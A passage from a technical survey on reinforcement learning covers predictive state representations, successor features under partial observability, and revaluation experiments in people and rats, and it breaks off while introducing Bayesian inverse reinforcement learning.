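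The term "world model" has become even broader. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers use it for one-step predictors, video generators and simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly. Results from Letcher, Richens and their colleagues give this wide usage some support. But if an agent has a world model whenever someone could recover P from it, then a planner, a successor agent and an agent that looks up values for many goals may all have one, even though they would respond differently to a blocked passage or a new reward. Knowing which calculation an agent performs when it chooses is more useful for predicting its response to such changes than knowing whether P can be recovered.

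## Predictive states when the agent cannot see the full state

Every agent so far has known which state it was in. A robot in a maze where the corridors look alike doesn't know this, so it can't tell which row of P or M applies. It has only its history of actions and observations, which it needs to reduce to a compact summary that it can use to predict what comes next.

### Beliefs about hidden states

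Researchers usually describe this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has states and transition probabilities as before, but the states are hidden. After each action, the agent receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the hidden state. The standard solution is to keep a belief, b, which gives the probability of each hidden state in light of the whole history. After action a and observation o, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

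b_new(s′) = Pr(o|s′,a) Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s) / Pr(o|b,a)

The denominator is the overall probability of the observation, and it makes the new beliefs add up to 1. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.5 to being in the east corridor and 0.5 to being in the west one. If it drives forward, it will see a door with probability 0.8 in the east corridor and 0.2 in the west one. If it sees a door, its belief in "east" rises from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

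Not knowing the state costs the agent something only if the possible states call for different actions. If there is food to the left in the east corridor and to the right in the west one, the robot should turn left, and it will find food with probability 0.8. A robot that could see its state would always find it. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, give an exact formula for this loss when there are two actions:

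loss = ½ ( E|δ| − |E δ| )

Here δ is the difference in cost between the two actions in each hidden state. For the robot, δ is 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, so the loss is ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.2, which better learning can't reduce. If the food were on the left in both corridors, the loss would be zero, even though the robot wouldn't know which corridor it was in.

A belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so an agent can plan with beliefs as it would with states. But to compute beliefs, the agent needs a model of states that it never observes, and such models are hard to learn. It could more simply remember the last few observations, but this fails when something important happened before that.

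### Tests in place of hidden states

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) proposed describing the agent's situation by predictions that the agent could check. A test is a sequence of actions and observations. Its prediction is the probability that the agent will see those observations if it takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose predictions determine the prediction for any other test.

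One example, the float-reset problem, has five hidden states in a row, and the agent starts in the rightmost one. The action "float" (f) moves it one place left or right with equal probability, except that a move past either end leaves it where it is. The agent always observes 0 after floating. The action "reset" (r) returns it to the rightmost state, and it observes 1 if it was already there and 0 if not. The test f0r1 means "float, see 0, reset, see 1".

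The table shows the predictions for five tests after four different histories.

| History | r1 | f0r1 | f0f0r1 | f0f0f0r1 | f0f0f0f0r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, or just after a reset | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| One float | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| Two floats | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Three floats | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.273 |

The prediction for r1 keeps falling towards 0.2 as the agent floats. An agent that remembers only its last ten steps can't predict it exactly, because ten floats and twelve floats look the same to it.

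### Core tests and how to update them

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) builds a general theory from an infinite version of this table, called the system-dynamics matrix. It has a row for every possible history h and a column for every possible test t, and each entry is the prediction p(t|h). The matrix fully describes how the environment behaves.

Although the matrix is infinite, its rank can be small. The rank is the largest number of columns of which none is a weighted sum of the others. In the float-reset problem it is 5, and the five tests in the table are one possible choice of such columns. Singh and colleagues call them core tests. If Q is the list of core tests, the agent's predictive state is the list of their current predictions, p(Q|h). For any other test t, there is a fixed list of weights m_t such that

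p(t|h) = p(Q|h)·m_t

For example, the test f0 always succeeds, and its weights are 1, 0, −12, 0 and 16. The weighted sum correctly predicts success with probability 1 both at the start, where it is 1 − 12 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.375 = 1, and after one float, where it is 0.5 − 12 × 0.375 + 16 × 0.3125 = 1.

After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates the prediction for each core test qᵢ:

p(qᵢ|hao) = p(aoqᵢ|h) / p(ao|h) = ( p(Q|h)·m_aoqᵢ ) / ( p(Q|h)·m_ao )

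The numerator is the prediction for a longer test, which consists of doing a, seeing o and then carrying out qᵢ. Dividing by the probability of o takes into account that the agent has now seen it. When the agent floats, the denominator is 1, and the new prediction for r1 is simply the old prediction for f0r1. The other predictions also move one place to the left, and only the last one needs a real calculation:

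0.0625 p(r1) − 0.0625 p(f0r1) − 0.75 p(f0f0r1) + 0.75 p(f0f0f0r1) + p(f0f0f0f0r1)

From the starting values, this gives 0.3125, as in the table. After a reset, all five predictions return to their starting values. The agent can follow these rules without representing the five hidden states.

### Hidden states and the number of core tests

Littman and colleagues proved that any process with n hidden states has a linear predictive state representation with at most n core tests. The reason is that the probability of passing a test is an average over the hidden states, weighted by the belief:

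p(t|h) = Σₛ b(s) u_t(s)

Here u_t(s) is the probability of passing test t from hidden state s, so a list of n numbers, one for each hidden state, describes each test completely. At most n such lists can be linearly independent, so the rank is at most n. Littman and colleagues also give a procedure for finding core tests from a hidden-state model. It extends the tests it has already found by adding one step to the front, and keeps each new test that is linearly independent of the rest. No test it finds is longer than n steps.

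The reverse doesn't hold. Singh and colleagues cite a rank-3 process, constructed by Herbert Jaeger, that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. Predictive states can describe it because their weights may be negative, like the −12 above, whereas a hidden-state model must use probabilities, which can't be negative.

An agent may need even fewer predictions if it doesn't have to combine them linearly. In the float-reset problem, r1 and f0r1 are enough, because their two values together identify the number of floats since the last reset. Singh and colleagues also describe a row of k bits. The agent sees only the leftmost bit, and it can rotate the row or flip that bit. With ten bits, the hidden-state model needs 1,024 states and the linear predictive representation needs 1,024 core tests. A nonlinear representation needs only 11 core tests, but its update is more complicated.

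Littman and colleagues hoped that predictive states would be easier to learn than hidden-state models, because an agent can measure how often a test succeeds. They left it to later work to show this.

### How predictive states differ from successor representations

Researchers use the word "predictive" for both, and both describe the present by what will follow. But they answer different questions.

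| | Predictive state | Successor representation |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | Observations | Visits to states |
| Which actions it assumes | Those listed in each test | Those of one policy |
| How it treats time | Keeps each step separate | Adds up all steps |
| Discount | None | γ |

At the start of the float-reset problem, the predictive state is [1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375], whatever the agent intends to do. By contrast, the expected discounted number of visits to the rightmost state, with γ = 0.9, is 10 if the agent always resets and about 3.8 if it always floats.

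A predictive state together with its weights is therefore a model of the environment. If the agent can see the state, the prediction for the one-step test "take action a, see s′" is the transition probability P(s′|s,a). An agent with predictive states can chain its updates to simulate any plan. If its policy becomes a poor one, it can work out a better policy, as a model-based agent would.

### Successor features for hidden states

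The two ideas can also be combined, using a belief or predictive state to describe the present and successor features to summarise the future. If the robot moves at random and is 80% sure that it is in the east corridor, its expected visit counts are 0.8 times the row of M for that corridor plus 0.2 times the row for the other. Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, built a model of the brain that works this way. It infers the expected features of the hidden state from noisy observations and multiplies them by (I − γT)⁻¹. T predicts how the features change in one step under the current policy, so the model's predictions hold only for that policy. They report that the model can learn in noisy environments where learning a policy directly from the observations fails.

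Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021), in *Successor Feature Sets*, remove this restriction by computing the successor features of every policy at once. They write the agent's belief or predictive state as a list of numbers, q. For any policy π, the successor features are a matrix times this list, A_π q. The successor feature set, Φ, is the collection of these matrices for all possible policies, and it satisfies its own Bellman equation:

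Φ = conv ∪ₐ [ Fₐ + γ Σₒ Φ Tₐₒ ]

Fₐ gives the features the agent expects immediately when it takes action a, and Tₐₒ updates its state after action a and observation o. The union collects the results for every first action, and "conv" adds the mixtures the agent could achieve by choosing at random.

In the islands example, the features could count visits to the four boats. From the home island at γ = 0.9, the policy that sails to B and takes B1 has features [0, 0, 0.81, 0], and the policies for the other boats have similar lists. When the rewards change to 0.675, 0.325, 0.85 and 0.15, the agent chooses the policy in its set with the highest value. That policy takes B1, with a value of 0.81 × 0.85 ≈ 0.69, so the agent sails to B, unlike the ordinary successor agent.

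An agent can also use the set to imitate a demonstrator. If the demonstrations average [0.405, 0, 0.405, 0], the agent can match that average by tossing a coin between A1 and B1, without working out what the demonstrator wanted.

An exact set can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps ahead, so Brantley and colleagues stored only its outermost points in 50 to 175 randomly chosen directions. Each direction corresponds roughly to one combination of rewards and circumstances. They gave their agent an accurate model and tested the method on a car that has to climb a hill and on an 18 by 18 grid, which the agent could see either fully or only through noisy observations. The method converged, but an error remained in directions they had not chosen. The error shrank when they stored more points and was larger with more features or poorer observations. The experiments show that the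 method works in small, known environments, but they don't expect this version to scale up.

### What a learned summary has to predict

Most current systems compress the history with a neural network instead of using hand-chosen tests. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) classifies these summaries by what an agent can predict from them. From an observation-predictive summary, the agent can predict the next reward and the next observation. From a self-predictive one, it can predict the next reward and the next value of the summary itself. The least demanding kind needs only enough information to give the long-run value of each action under the best policy. If a light in the maze flickers in a regular pattern unrelated to the food, an observation-predictive summary has to track the pattern, while a self-predictive one can leave it out.

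Ni and colleagues proved that every observation-predictive summary is also self-predictive, and that every self-predictive summary is enough to determine the optimal values, but that neither converse holds. They place belief states in the observation-predictive group and relate predictive state representations to that group. They class successor features as a weak form of self-predictive representation because they give only the average of what comes next, not its full distribution.

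They also proved that an agent with exact optimal values and a self-predictive summary z doesn't have to learn the rewards separately, because they follow from the rest:

R(z,a) = Q(z,a) − γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(z′,a′) ]

An observer with access to the agent's values and its predictions of z could use the same formula to calculate the expected rewards.

Several papers from 2026 reduce what the agent has to predict even further. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), the agent has a precisely defined task, such as visiting one place and then another. The agent's summary needs to predict only whether the agent will complete the task, so the summary can be much smaller than a classical predictive state. Meng and colleagues studied choices between two actions where the penalty is the squared distance between the final position and a goal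 in a plane. They proved that three numbers are enough to choose correctly for every goal: the difference in average final position (two numbers) and the difference in average squared distance from the origin. The difference in average position alone is not enough. If one action always ends at the origin and the other ends one metre to the left or right with equal probability, their average positions are the same, but the second action's average penalty is 1 higher whatever the goal.

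*BeJEPA* (2026), a system for controlling humanoid robots, returns to successor features for one fixed policy at a time. It handles hidden information by including the controller's history in the state.

### Rewards that predictive states cannot express

Littman and colleagues wanted to predict an environment, not control it, so they left rewards out. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls predictive states sufficient to describe the underlying hidden states. This is true for predicting observations, but Baisero and Amato (2021) showed in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* that it can fail for rewards.

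In one of their examples, an agent carries loads along a corridor of five cells. It earns a reward of 1 for picking up a load at the left end when it is empty, and 1 for dropping a load at the right end. It observes only whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between. There are ten hidden states, because the agent can be loaded or empty in each cell. But no future observation depends on the load, so five core tests are enough. The predictive state therefore does not record the load, even though the rewards depend on it.

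The closest approximation gives a reward of 0.5 at each end, whether or not the agent is carrying anything. The best policy for the true rewards is to walk back and forth, but for the approximate ones it is to go to one end and stay there. Over 100 steps on the true task, the agent that planned with the approximate rewards earned 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for an agent that moved at random.

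Baisero and Amato proved that predictive states can express a reward function linearly only if, for each action, the rewards across the hidden states are a weighted sum of the core tests' success probabilities from those states. This condition always holds when there are as many core tests as hidden states. When it doesn't hold, even a nonlinear function of the predictive state may be unable to express the rewards. For example, if the agent always receives the same observation, its predictive state stays the same even when the hidden state changes and the rewards change with it.

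Of 63 standard problems checked, 8 failed the condition, and in those the approximation usually changed the task substantially. In each of the 8, the largest error was at least half the size of the largest true reward. Six of the 8 could be solved, and in five of those six the policy based on approximate rewards earned less than the best policy.

Their remedy is to include rewards in the predictions. In a reward-predictive state representation, the agent also predicts quantities of the form

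r(qa|h) = Pr(q|h) × R(hq,a)

This is the probability that test q succeeds, multiplied by the expected reward for then taking action a. Adding a dummy action whose reward is always 1 keeps the ordinary test predictions in the same system. The agent still needs at most as many core predictions as there are hidden states, and it can express any reward function over those states. In all six problems, planning with this representation matched the best policy.

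A simpler fix is to treat the reward as one more observation. Baisero and Amato object that an agent may receive rewards only during training. They add that observing rewards changes the task, because the agent can use them to work out the hidden state.

An observer inferring such an agent's preferences has to consider what its states can represent. If the carrying agent stands at the loading end all day, the observer may conclude that it likes being there. That fairly describes the rewards the agent plans with, but its designer may have rewarded it for deliveries, which its predictive states couldn't express. If the agent instead keeps walking back and forth, it probably has some record of its load. Without one, its predictive state in the middle of the corridor would be the same whichever way it was walking, so the same move would be best each time unless it was indifferent between the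 two directions.

An agent with ordinary predictive states also cannot plan for anything that will never affect its observations, such as whether somebody opens a parcel after the agent has left. A person may care about such outcomes. If an agent cannot represent an outcome, behaviour that ignores it is weak evidence of indifference.

The observer can at least avoid adding the same limitation to the analysis by describing possible preferences as rewards over hidden states. Baisero and Amato proved that if a finite hidden-state model exists, rewards over its states can express every linear reward function over predictive states. However, some of these hidden-state rewards will be impossible to tell apart. For example, a designer's reward of 1 for loading when empty and a reward of 0.5 for being at the loading end become the same reward function over the carrying agent's predictive states,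 and lead to the same behaviour.

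## Testing which kind of prediction a person or animal uses

Experimenters can't look up whether a person or a rat stores transitions, visit counts or values, as the designer of an artificial agent can. They have to rely on changes to the task that would make these three kinds of agent choose differently from one another.

### Train, change, probe

A revaluation experiment has three phases:

1. The person or animal learns the whole task, from the starting state to the rewards, until it reliably prefers the better route.
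2. The experimenter changes one thing further along the route. Trials now begin beyond the starting state, so the person can learn about the change without travelling to it from the start.
3. The experimenter returns the person to the starting state and records the first choice.

If people could go from the start to the part that changed during the second phase, even a model-free agent would eventually adjust, and researchers could learn little from the first choice. Most experiments also include a control condition, in which nothing changes that should affect the choice, to measure how often people switch because they have forgotten something or are choosing carelessly.

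| Change learned away from the start | Model-free | Successor | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rewards, old route choices still useful | Keeps old choice | Switches | Switches |
| New transitions | Keeps old choice | Keeps old choice | Switches |
| New reward that requires a new policy | Keeps old choice | Keeps old choice | Switches |
| Nothing relevant (control) | Keeps old choice | Keeps old choice | Keeps old choice |

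The first three rows list the changes that Russek and colleagues simulated. The successor column applies to an agent that learned M from direct experience while pursuing the old rewards.

Many older experiments changed only the reward. For example, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter lets it eat its fill, then tests whether it still presses. A rat that stops isn't relying on stored values alone. But it may have either planned with a transition model or multiplied an unchanged visit count for the food by a lower reward. Only a transition change or a policy change can distinguish these two possibilities.

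### Reward changes against transition changes

Momennejad and colleagues made this comparison in people in 2017. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. Each game had two sequences of three pictures that ended in different rewards, laid out like the crossed paths described earlier. People watched the sequences without choosing between them, and sorted each picture as a face, a scene or an object to keep their attention. The second phase started from the middle pictures. In eight games the two rewards swapped, in eight the middle pictures swapped endings, and in four nothing changed. People then rated which starting picture they preferred.

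Participants' ratings shifted more after reward changes than after transition changes (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also shifted more after transition changes than in the control games (t(57) = 9.05), where the average shift was indistinguishable from zero. People took longer to answer after transition changes than after reward changes (t(57) = 2.08). *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the difference between the two conditions as subtle, and notes that people did well above chance in both but were far from perfect.

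None of the three agents alone would produce this pattern, and neither would a mixture of model-free and model-based values, because it would weaken both adjustments by the same amount. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine successor and model-based predictions. The slower answers fit this idea if people plan more when their visit counts are out of date.

They also fitted this mixture to the data, but the fit adds little evidence. The model had two adjustable numbers and was fitted to two average shifts, so it could have matched almost any result in which reward changes had the larger effect.

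A simpler explanation of the gap is that people learn about new transitions more slowly than about new rewards. But in the first experiment, the researchers regularly asked people which middle picture they now preferred, and people learned to answer correctly about equally fast after both kinds of change. The second experiment tested this explanation more directly by adding a policy change.

In that experiment, people recruited online guided a character through the rooms of a castle. Of the 115 participants, 27 were excluded because they hadn't learned the best choices in at least one game, which left 88. Room 1 led to rooms 2 and 3, and each of these led to rooms with rewards. At first, the best reward was in room 6, which people could reach only through room 3. In the policy condition, a large new reward then appeared in room 4. To collect it, people had to go to room 2 and make a different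 choice there. In the transition condition, the available doors changed. People had nine trials, all starting beyond room 1, to learn about each change, and then made a single choice in room 1.

The odds of switching were about 2.2 times as high after reward changes as after transition changes, and 1.9 times as high as after policy changes. Switching did not differ significantly between transition and policy changes, and people switched more after all three kinds of change than in the control game. If slow learning about transitions had caused the gap, people should have switched as often after the policy change as after the reward change, because the policy change also required them to learn only about a reward.

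The partial success after transition changes is harder to interpret. During the second phase, people could learn in a model-free way that a middle picture or room had become better or worse. Back at the start, they then only needed to remember which picture or room came next and look up its new value, which takes much less calculation than planning all the way to the reward.

### Following choices from trial to trial

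One decisive choice per game reveals little about any individual, so Kahn and Daw designed the islands game to measure strategies continuously. Their 100 participants each made 200 journeys. Between journeys, one of the four boats, picked at random, visited the home island and either delivered treasure or didn't. Participants didn't choose an island during these visits, so a model-free agent would learn nothing from them about which island to choose.

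When a visiting boat brought treasure, people were more likely to sail to that boat's island next. They must have used some knowledge of where the boat belonged, but model-based and successor agents would use it differently. Suppose island A has two boats, A1 and A2, and a visit from A1 raises a person's estimate of A1's value from 0.3 to 0.6. A model-based agent values the island by its better boat, so the visit raises the island's value if A2 is worth 0.2 but not if A2 is worth 0.8. A successor agent values the island by the boats it usually takes there, so the visit raises the island's value if the agent has been taking A1, whatever A2 is worth.

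Kahn and Daw looked for both patterns with a regression that predicted whether a person would sail to the visiting boat's island. Treasure raised the log-odds of sailing there by 0.743 more if the other boat on that island had last brought nothing, which is the model-based pattern. It raised them by 0.384 more if the person had taken the visiting boat on their last trip to that island, which is the successor pattern. When neither condition held, treasure had almost no effect (0.0002).

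Kahn and Daw also fitted a fuller model, which learned from all earlier trials and combined model-based, successor and model-free agents. It gave the first two almost equal weights, 0.88 and 0.87, and the model-free agent a weight of 0.37. The earlier coefficients therefore don't mean that people planned twice as much as they used visit counts.

The game also tested whether people change strategy when their visit counts become unreliable. The chances of reward changed 21 times. Fifteen changes kept the better boat on each island the same, so the old boat choices still showed which island was best. The other six reversed the better boat on each island. Kahn and Daw measured the successor agent's share of the combined successor and model-based influence. It was 0.604 after changes that kept the better boats the same (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.71) and 0.336 after changes that reversed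 them (0.20 to 0.50).

For 93 of the 100 people, the estimated share was higher after changes that kept the old boat choices valid. These aren't 93 independent confirmations, because the method pulls individual estimates towards the group average. More reassuringly, the analysis found no significant shift in simulated agents that didn't adapt their strategy to the kind of change.

People may not have two separate systems that they switch between. Linear reinforcement learning, in which λ sets how strongly old choices influence values, reproduced the main results with a single calculation. The estimated λ was lower after changes that reversed the better boats, which means people's choices were closer to planning. The two-system and single-calculation accounts predict nearly the same choices in this game, so its results can't show which is right.

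### A larger experiment with a different pattern

The castle and islands experiments both suggest that people use counts based on their own past choices. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, report a result that doesn't fit this. They tested 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers. They suspected that evidence about habits in addiction is inconsistent partly because the usual tests can't detect successor representations.

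Half the participants searched a virtual apartment for cash, and the other half collected drinks in a virtual bar. Each environment had ten rooms arranged in five stages. Participants first made four guided trips, which covered every route once, and then 20 trips on which they chose freely. The next nine trips started from the third stage and introduced a change. Participants then chose a route from the first room five times, without seeing the outcome.

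The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task adjusted far better to reward changes than to transition changes. After transition changes, they switched no more often than in the control condition. But they handled policy changes as well as reward changes, which an agent relying on counts learned under its old policy shouldn't be able to do. They had hardly ever tried the worst route during free choice, and those who had tried it more often did not adjust better to policy changes.

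| Experiment | Transition compared with reward changes | Policy compared with reward changes | Transition changes compared with control | Response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momennejad and colleagues, pictures | Worse | Not tested | More switching | Slower after transition changes |
| Momennejad and colleagues, castle | Worse | Worse | More switching | Not compared here |
| Musial and colleagues, low-risk drinkers in the apartment | Worse | No significant difference | No significant difference | Faster after transition changes |
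| Musial and colleagues, all 520 people | Worse | No significant difference | More switching | Faster after transition changes |

Across all 520 people, the odds of switching were about 25 times as high after reward changes as after transition changes. This gap was no larger in high-risk drinkers than in low-risk drinkers. In both groups, the gap was smaller in the bar, and model fits suggested that people relied more on model-free values there.

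Musial and colleagues considered two main explanations. People might plan with a transition model but update its transitions more slowly than its rewards, though the castle experiment seemed to rule this out. Or they might use a successor representation for a random policy, learned on the guided trips and kept while they made their own choices. Such an agent has counts for every route, so it can find a new reward anywhere, but it fails when transitions change.

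The evidence favours random-policy counts, though not strongly. The best-fitting version of each model included some model-free choice. Across all participants, the random-policy model had an average score of 126 and the planner with slow transition learning had 131, where lower is better. Musial and colleagues present this difference as descriptive. They also point to response times, which averaged 552 milliseconds after transition changes, 599 after reward changes and 616 after policy changes. Planning should have taken extra time, but someone who hadn't learned the new transitions would also have had no reason to hesitate.

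The longer routes may explain why people did worse on transition changes than in the earlier experiments. The second phase began in the third stage, so people could not learn new values for the second-stage rooms. Looking one step ahead from the start would therefore have given the wrong answer. Musial and colleagues suggest instead that people did worse because planning takes more effort in a larger environment.

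### How people learn long-run predictions

The random-policy explanation requires fast learning. If people corrected only one row of M at a time, as in the temporal-difference rule described earlier, four guided trips wouldn't be enough to learn every route. An agent can learn faster with an eligibility trace, a fading record of the states it has recently visited. At each step, it corrects the row of every state s in proportion to that state's trace:

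M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α × trace(s) × (temporal-difference error)

After each step, the agent multiplies every trace by γ and by a trace parameter between 0 and 1. If the parameter is 0, only the row for the latest state changes, as before. If it is 1, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent in the three-state corridor learns the correct row for s1, [1, 0.9, 0.81], in one walk instead of three.

*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (Kahn, Bassett and Daw, 2025) analysed reaction times from an earlier experiment to test which rule people use. People saw 1,500 cues in a row and pressed the matching key or pair of keys as quickly as they could. They did not know that the sequence followed a random walk on a network. The experiment used three kinds of network, with 173 to 185 people for each. People respond faster to cues they expect, so researchers can infer their predictions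 from reaction times, without any choices or rewards.

In one kind of network, 15 cues formed three clusters. Earlier work had found that people slow down when the sequence crosses into another cluster, even though that step is as likely as a step within the cluster. A successor representation can explain this, unlike a one-step transition model, because a cue in another cluster is less likely to appear over the next several steps.

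To the researchers' surprise, the best single predictor of reaction times was how often each cue had appeared recently. Adding a successor representation improved the fit for all three kinds of network, and did so more than adding a one-step model. The estimated trace parameter averaged between 0.64 and 0.79, so people seemed to learn mostly through traces. Fixing it at 1 made the fit worse, so they may also use the step-by-step rule to some extent. Kahn and colleagues also tried recomputing M from a learned one-step model, but this did not help explain the reaction times any further.

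They then looked for traces directly. Suppose cue S appears, then another cue, then T, and then S and T again. An agent with traces strengthens its prediction of T from S the first time through, while an agent without them doesn't. People responded to the second T about 30 milliseconds faster than in similar sequences that didn't begin with S. In a comparable test of the step-by-step rule, the difference was only 3.5 milliseconds, which wasn't significant. But that test used about 15,000 observations instead of 94,000, and couldn't rule out an effect as large as the one for traces.

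Traces make it more plausible that people learned every route from four guided trips, and Musial and colleagues suggest them as one possible mechanism. Traces wouldn't help a successor agent with a transition change, because the trace for the starting state has faded by the time the agent discovers the change. People may also use different methods to predict cues and choose routes. The reaction-time experiment gave people no goals to reach, so it couldn't show whether they would use the same predictions to make decisions.

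### What rats learn from exploring

Experiments with rats provide another test. If an animal's predictions depend on its past behaviour, how it explored a maze should affect how fast it later learns to find food there. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) compares simulated agents with older experiments on latent learning, which is learning about a place before it contains a reward.

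In one of these experiments, by Karn and Munn, some rats explored a maze on trials that ended when they reached the place where food would later appear. Others explored for the same time, but the experimenters removed them from wherever they were. The first group later learned the route to the food fastest, and the second group still did better than rats that had never explored. In another experiment, by Sutherland and Linggard, rats had to find a hidden platform in a pool. Rats that had previously been on a platform in a different place were at first slower than rats new to the pool, but soon overtook them.

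Menezes and colleagues simulated a neural-network version of the successor agent, with 50 unrewarded trials followed by 50 rewarded ones. Like the rats, the agent learned fastest when its exploration had ended at the future goal. An agent based on Dyna didn't show these differences between kinds of exploration. They conclude that the successor representation's dependence on policy explains the rats' behaviour.

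Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers simulated exploration trials that ended at a set place. They had the successor agent repeatedly replay a transition from the goal to itself, to imitate the time rats spent confined there, and this raises the predicted visits to the goal. They didn't do this for the agent that explored without a set endpoint. The rats might also have liked being taken out of the maze, in which case the endpoint was already a reward. And Dyna is only one way of using a model, so its failure doesn't rule out that the rats were planning.

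One simulation suggests a new experiment. When one-way doors guided exploration and the researchers then removed them, the successor agent learned the route within a strict time limit, but the Dyna agent didn't. Daub's earlier study of doors in rats had no such condition.

Brain evidence is also suggestive but indirect. Musial and colleagues note that the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, seems to hold maps that resemble successor representations. Kahn and colleagues point out that learning M by the step-by-step rule requires a separate error for every future state, while the dopamine system seems better suited to broadcasting a single error about reward. Learning from traces alone would avoid this problem, because each connection could store a local record of recent activity. Even a clear map of future states in the brain wouldn't show that a person multiplies it by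 rewards when choosing.

### Rival explanations

A mixture of successor and model-based values can fit any level of success after transition changes, as long as it is no higher than success after reward changes. The islands experiment is stronger evidence because its two signatures can vary independently, and because the researchers predicted when people's reliance on each strategy would change.

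A person with a successor representation could also partly adjust to transition changes by replaying journeys between trials, without any planning at the moment of choice. The slower answers in the first experiment by Momennejad and colleagues fit planning at that moment better, although people might also replay memories while they decide. Musial and colleagues argue that the failure of their low-risk drinkers in the apartment counts against replay. But simulated agents with too little replay fail in the same way, so the drinkers may just not have replayed enough.

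People might also store neither P nor M. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* proposes that they store separate memories, each recording what they saw, the context and what followed. The context is a running blend of recent events. When people face a new decision, they recall the memories that best match the present situation and average their outcomes. Old memories remain, so a memory of the original route may conflict with a memory of the changed link. The paper reports that simulations of this process reproduce the gap between reward and transition changes.

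This explanation overlaps with the successor account. Kahn and colleagues note that in a closely related theory of memory, the blended context can work just like an eligibility trace, and that the theory amounts to learning a successor representation as long as no item repeats. The theories differ once people see an item again, so experiments with many repetitions could help tell them apart.

People may also have misunderstood the task. Someone who believes that a new link applies only on trips that start in the middle has good reason to ignore it when choosing from the start. Both the castle experiment and the study by Musial and colleagues required people to answer every question about the instructions correctly before starting. These checks make general confusion unlikely, but they came before the changes, so they couldn't show whether a person had noticed a particular new link or expected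 it to last. Kahn and Daw told people that a boat had the same chance of treasure whether it visited them or they sailed to it. Most people clearly took the visits into account, which they wouldn't have done if they had ignored this instruction.

### Controls and decisive results

A tester should ask people where the changed link now leads. If they don't know, their choice reveals little about how they plan. The change should also lie far enough from the start that looking up the new value of the next state isn't enough to solve the task. The tester should record every route people have taken, including guided trips, because early experience could give them counts for routes they later avoid.

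Simulating each agent in the exact task before testing anyone also helps. When Musial and colleagues did this, the successor agent showed the expected gap only if it discounted the future heavily. With weak discounting, it failed after every kind of change. It also often failed to learn the best route initially, while at most 6% of people failed to learn it in any one condition. A person who doesn't show the gap might therefore still be using a successor representation.

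Musial and colleagues suggest adding more trials to the second phase. With more trials, a planner that learns transitions slowly should adjust better to transition changes, but a successor agent shouldn't, because it still never revisits the start. Other variations could test the remaining explanations.

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Only model-free values | People switch after a change they learned away from the start |
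| Counts from the person's old policy | People adjust to policy changes as well as to reward changes, without having tried the relevant route often |
| Counts from a random policy | People adjust to reward changes but not to policy changes |
| Model-based planning | People can describe the new link but still choose the old route |
| Planning with slow learning of transitions | Further practice with the new link makes no difference |
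| A mixture of successor and model-based values | People adjust better to transition changes than to equally well-learned reward changes |
| Successor representation with replay | A longer rest before the final choice makes no difference |
| Recall of separate memories | Restoring the context in which people learned the change makes no difference |

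## Inferring preferences when the agent's learning rule is known

Once experiments have shown how an agent predicts the future, an observer can try to infer what it wants. Inverse reinforcement learning requires a behavioural model, the observer's assumption about how the agent's rewards produce its actions. Even when this assumption is right, many reward functions may fit the same behaviour. The same choice can also be evidence for opposite preferences when different kinds of agent make it.

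### Where each agent stores its preferences

A model-based agent stores its rewards, R, separately from its transition model, P, so if it stops liking something, R changes and P stays the same. A successor agent also stores R separately from its visit counts, M. In the neural-network version that *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes, the agent learns its reward weights independently of its successor features. An engineer who could inspect either agent would find its current preferences in R. The successor agent's M also contains traces of earlier preferences, because the agent learned its visit counts while pursuing what it liked at the time. If M counts only visits to boats A2 and B2, the agent probably once liked those boats best.

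A model-free agent's stored values combine the reward in a state with predicted later rewards. In the three-state corridor, a stored value of 8.1 for s1 could mean that the agent likes s1 itself, or that it expects a reward of 10 two steps later. An engineer who knows the transitions can separate the two by subtracting the discounted value of the next state. For s1 this gives 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0, so the agent gets no reward from s1 itself.

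The subtraction fails when the stored values are out of date. Suppose the boats' rewards have changed to 0.675, 0.325, 0.85 and 0.15. The model-free agent now values its best boat on island A at 0.675 but still values the island at 0.85. Subtracting gives a reward of 0.175 for simply being on island A, which the agent never received.

### The inference rule

Usually the observer can't inspect the agent and sees only its choices. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate reward function:

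Pr(R | choices, learning rule) ∝ Pr(choices | R, learning rule) × Pr(R)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and Pr(R) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to R before seeing any choices. The observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combined prior knowledge and evidence from an expert's actions in this way to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

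The learning rule matters because it determines the values that the agent would calculate from each candidate R. The observer also has to allow for mistakes, and commonly assumes that the agent chooses by a softmax:

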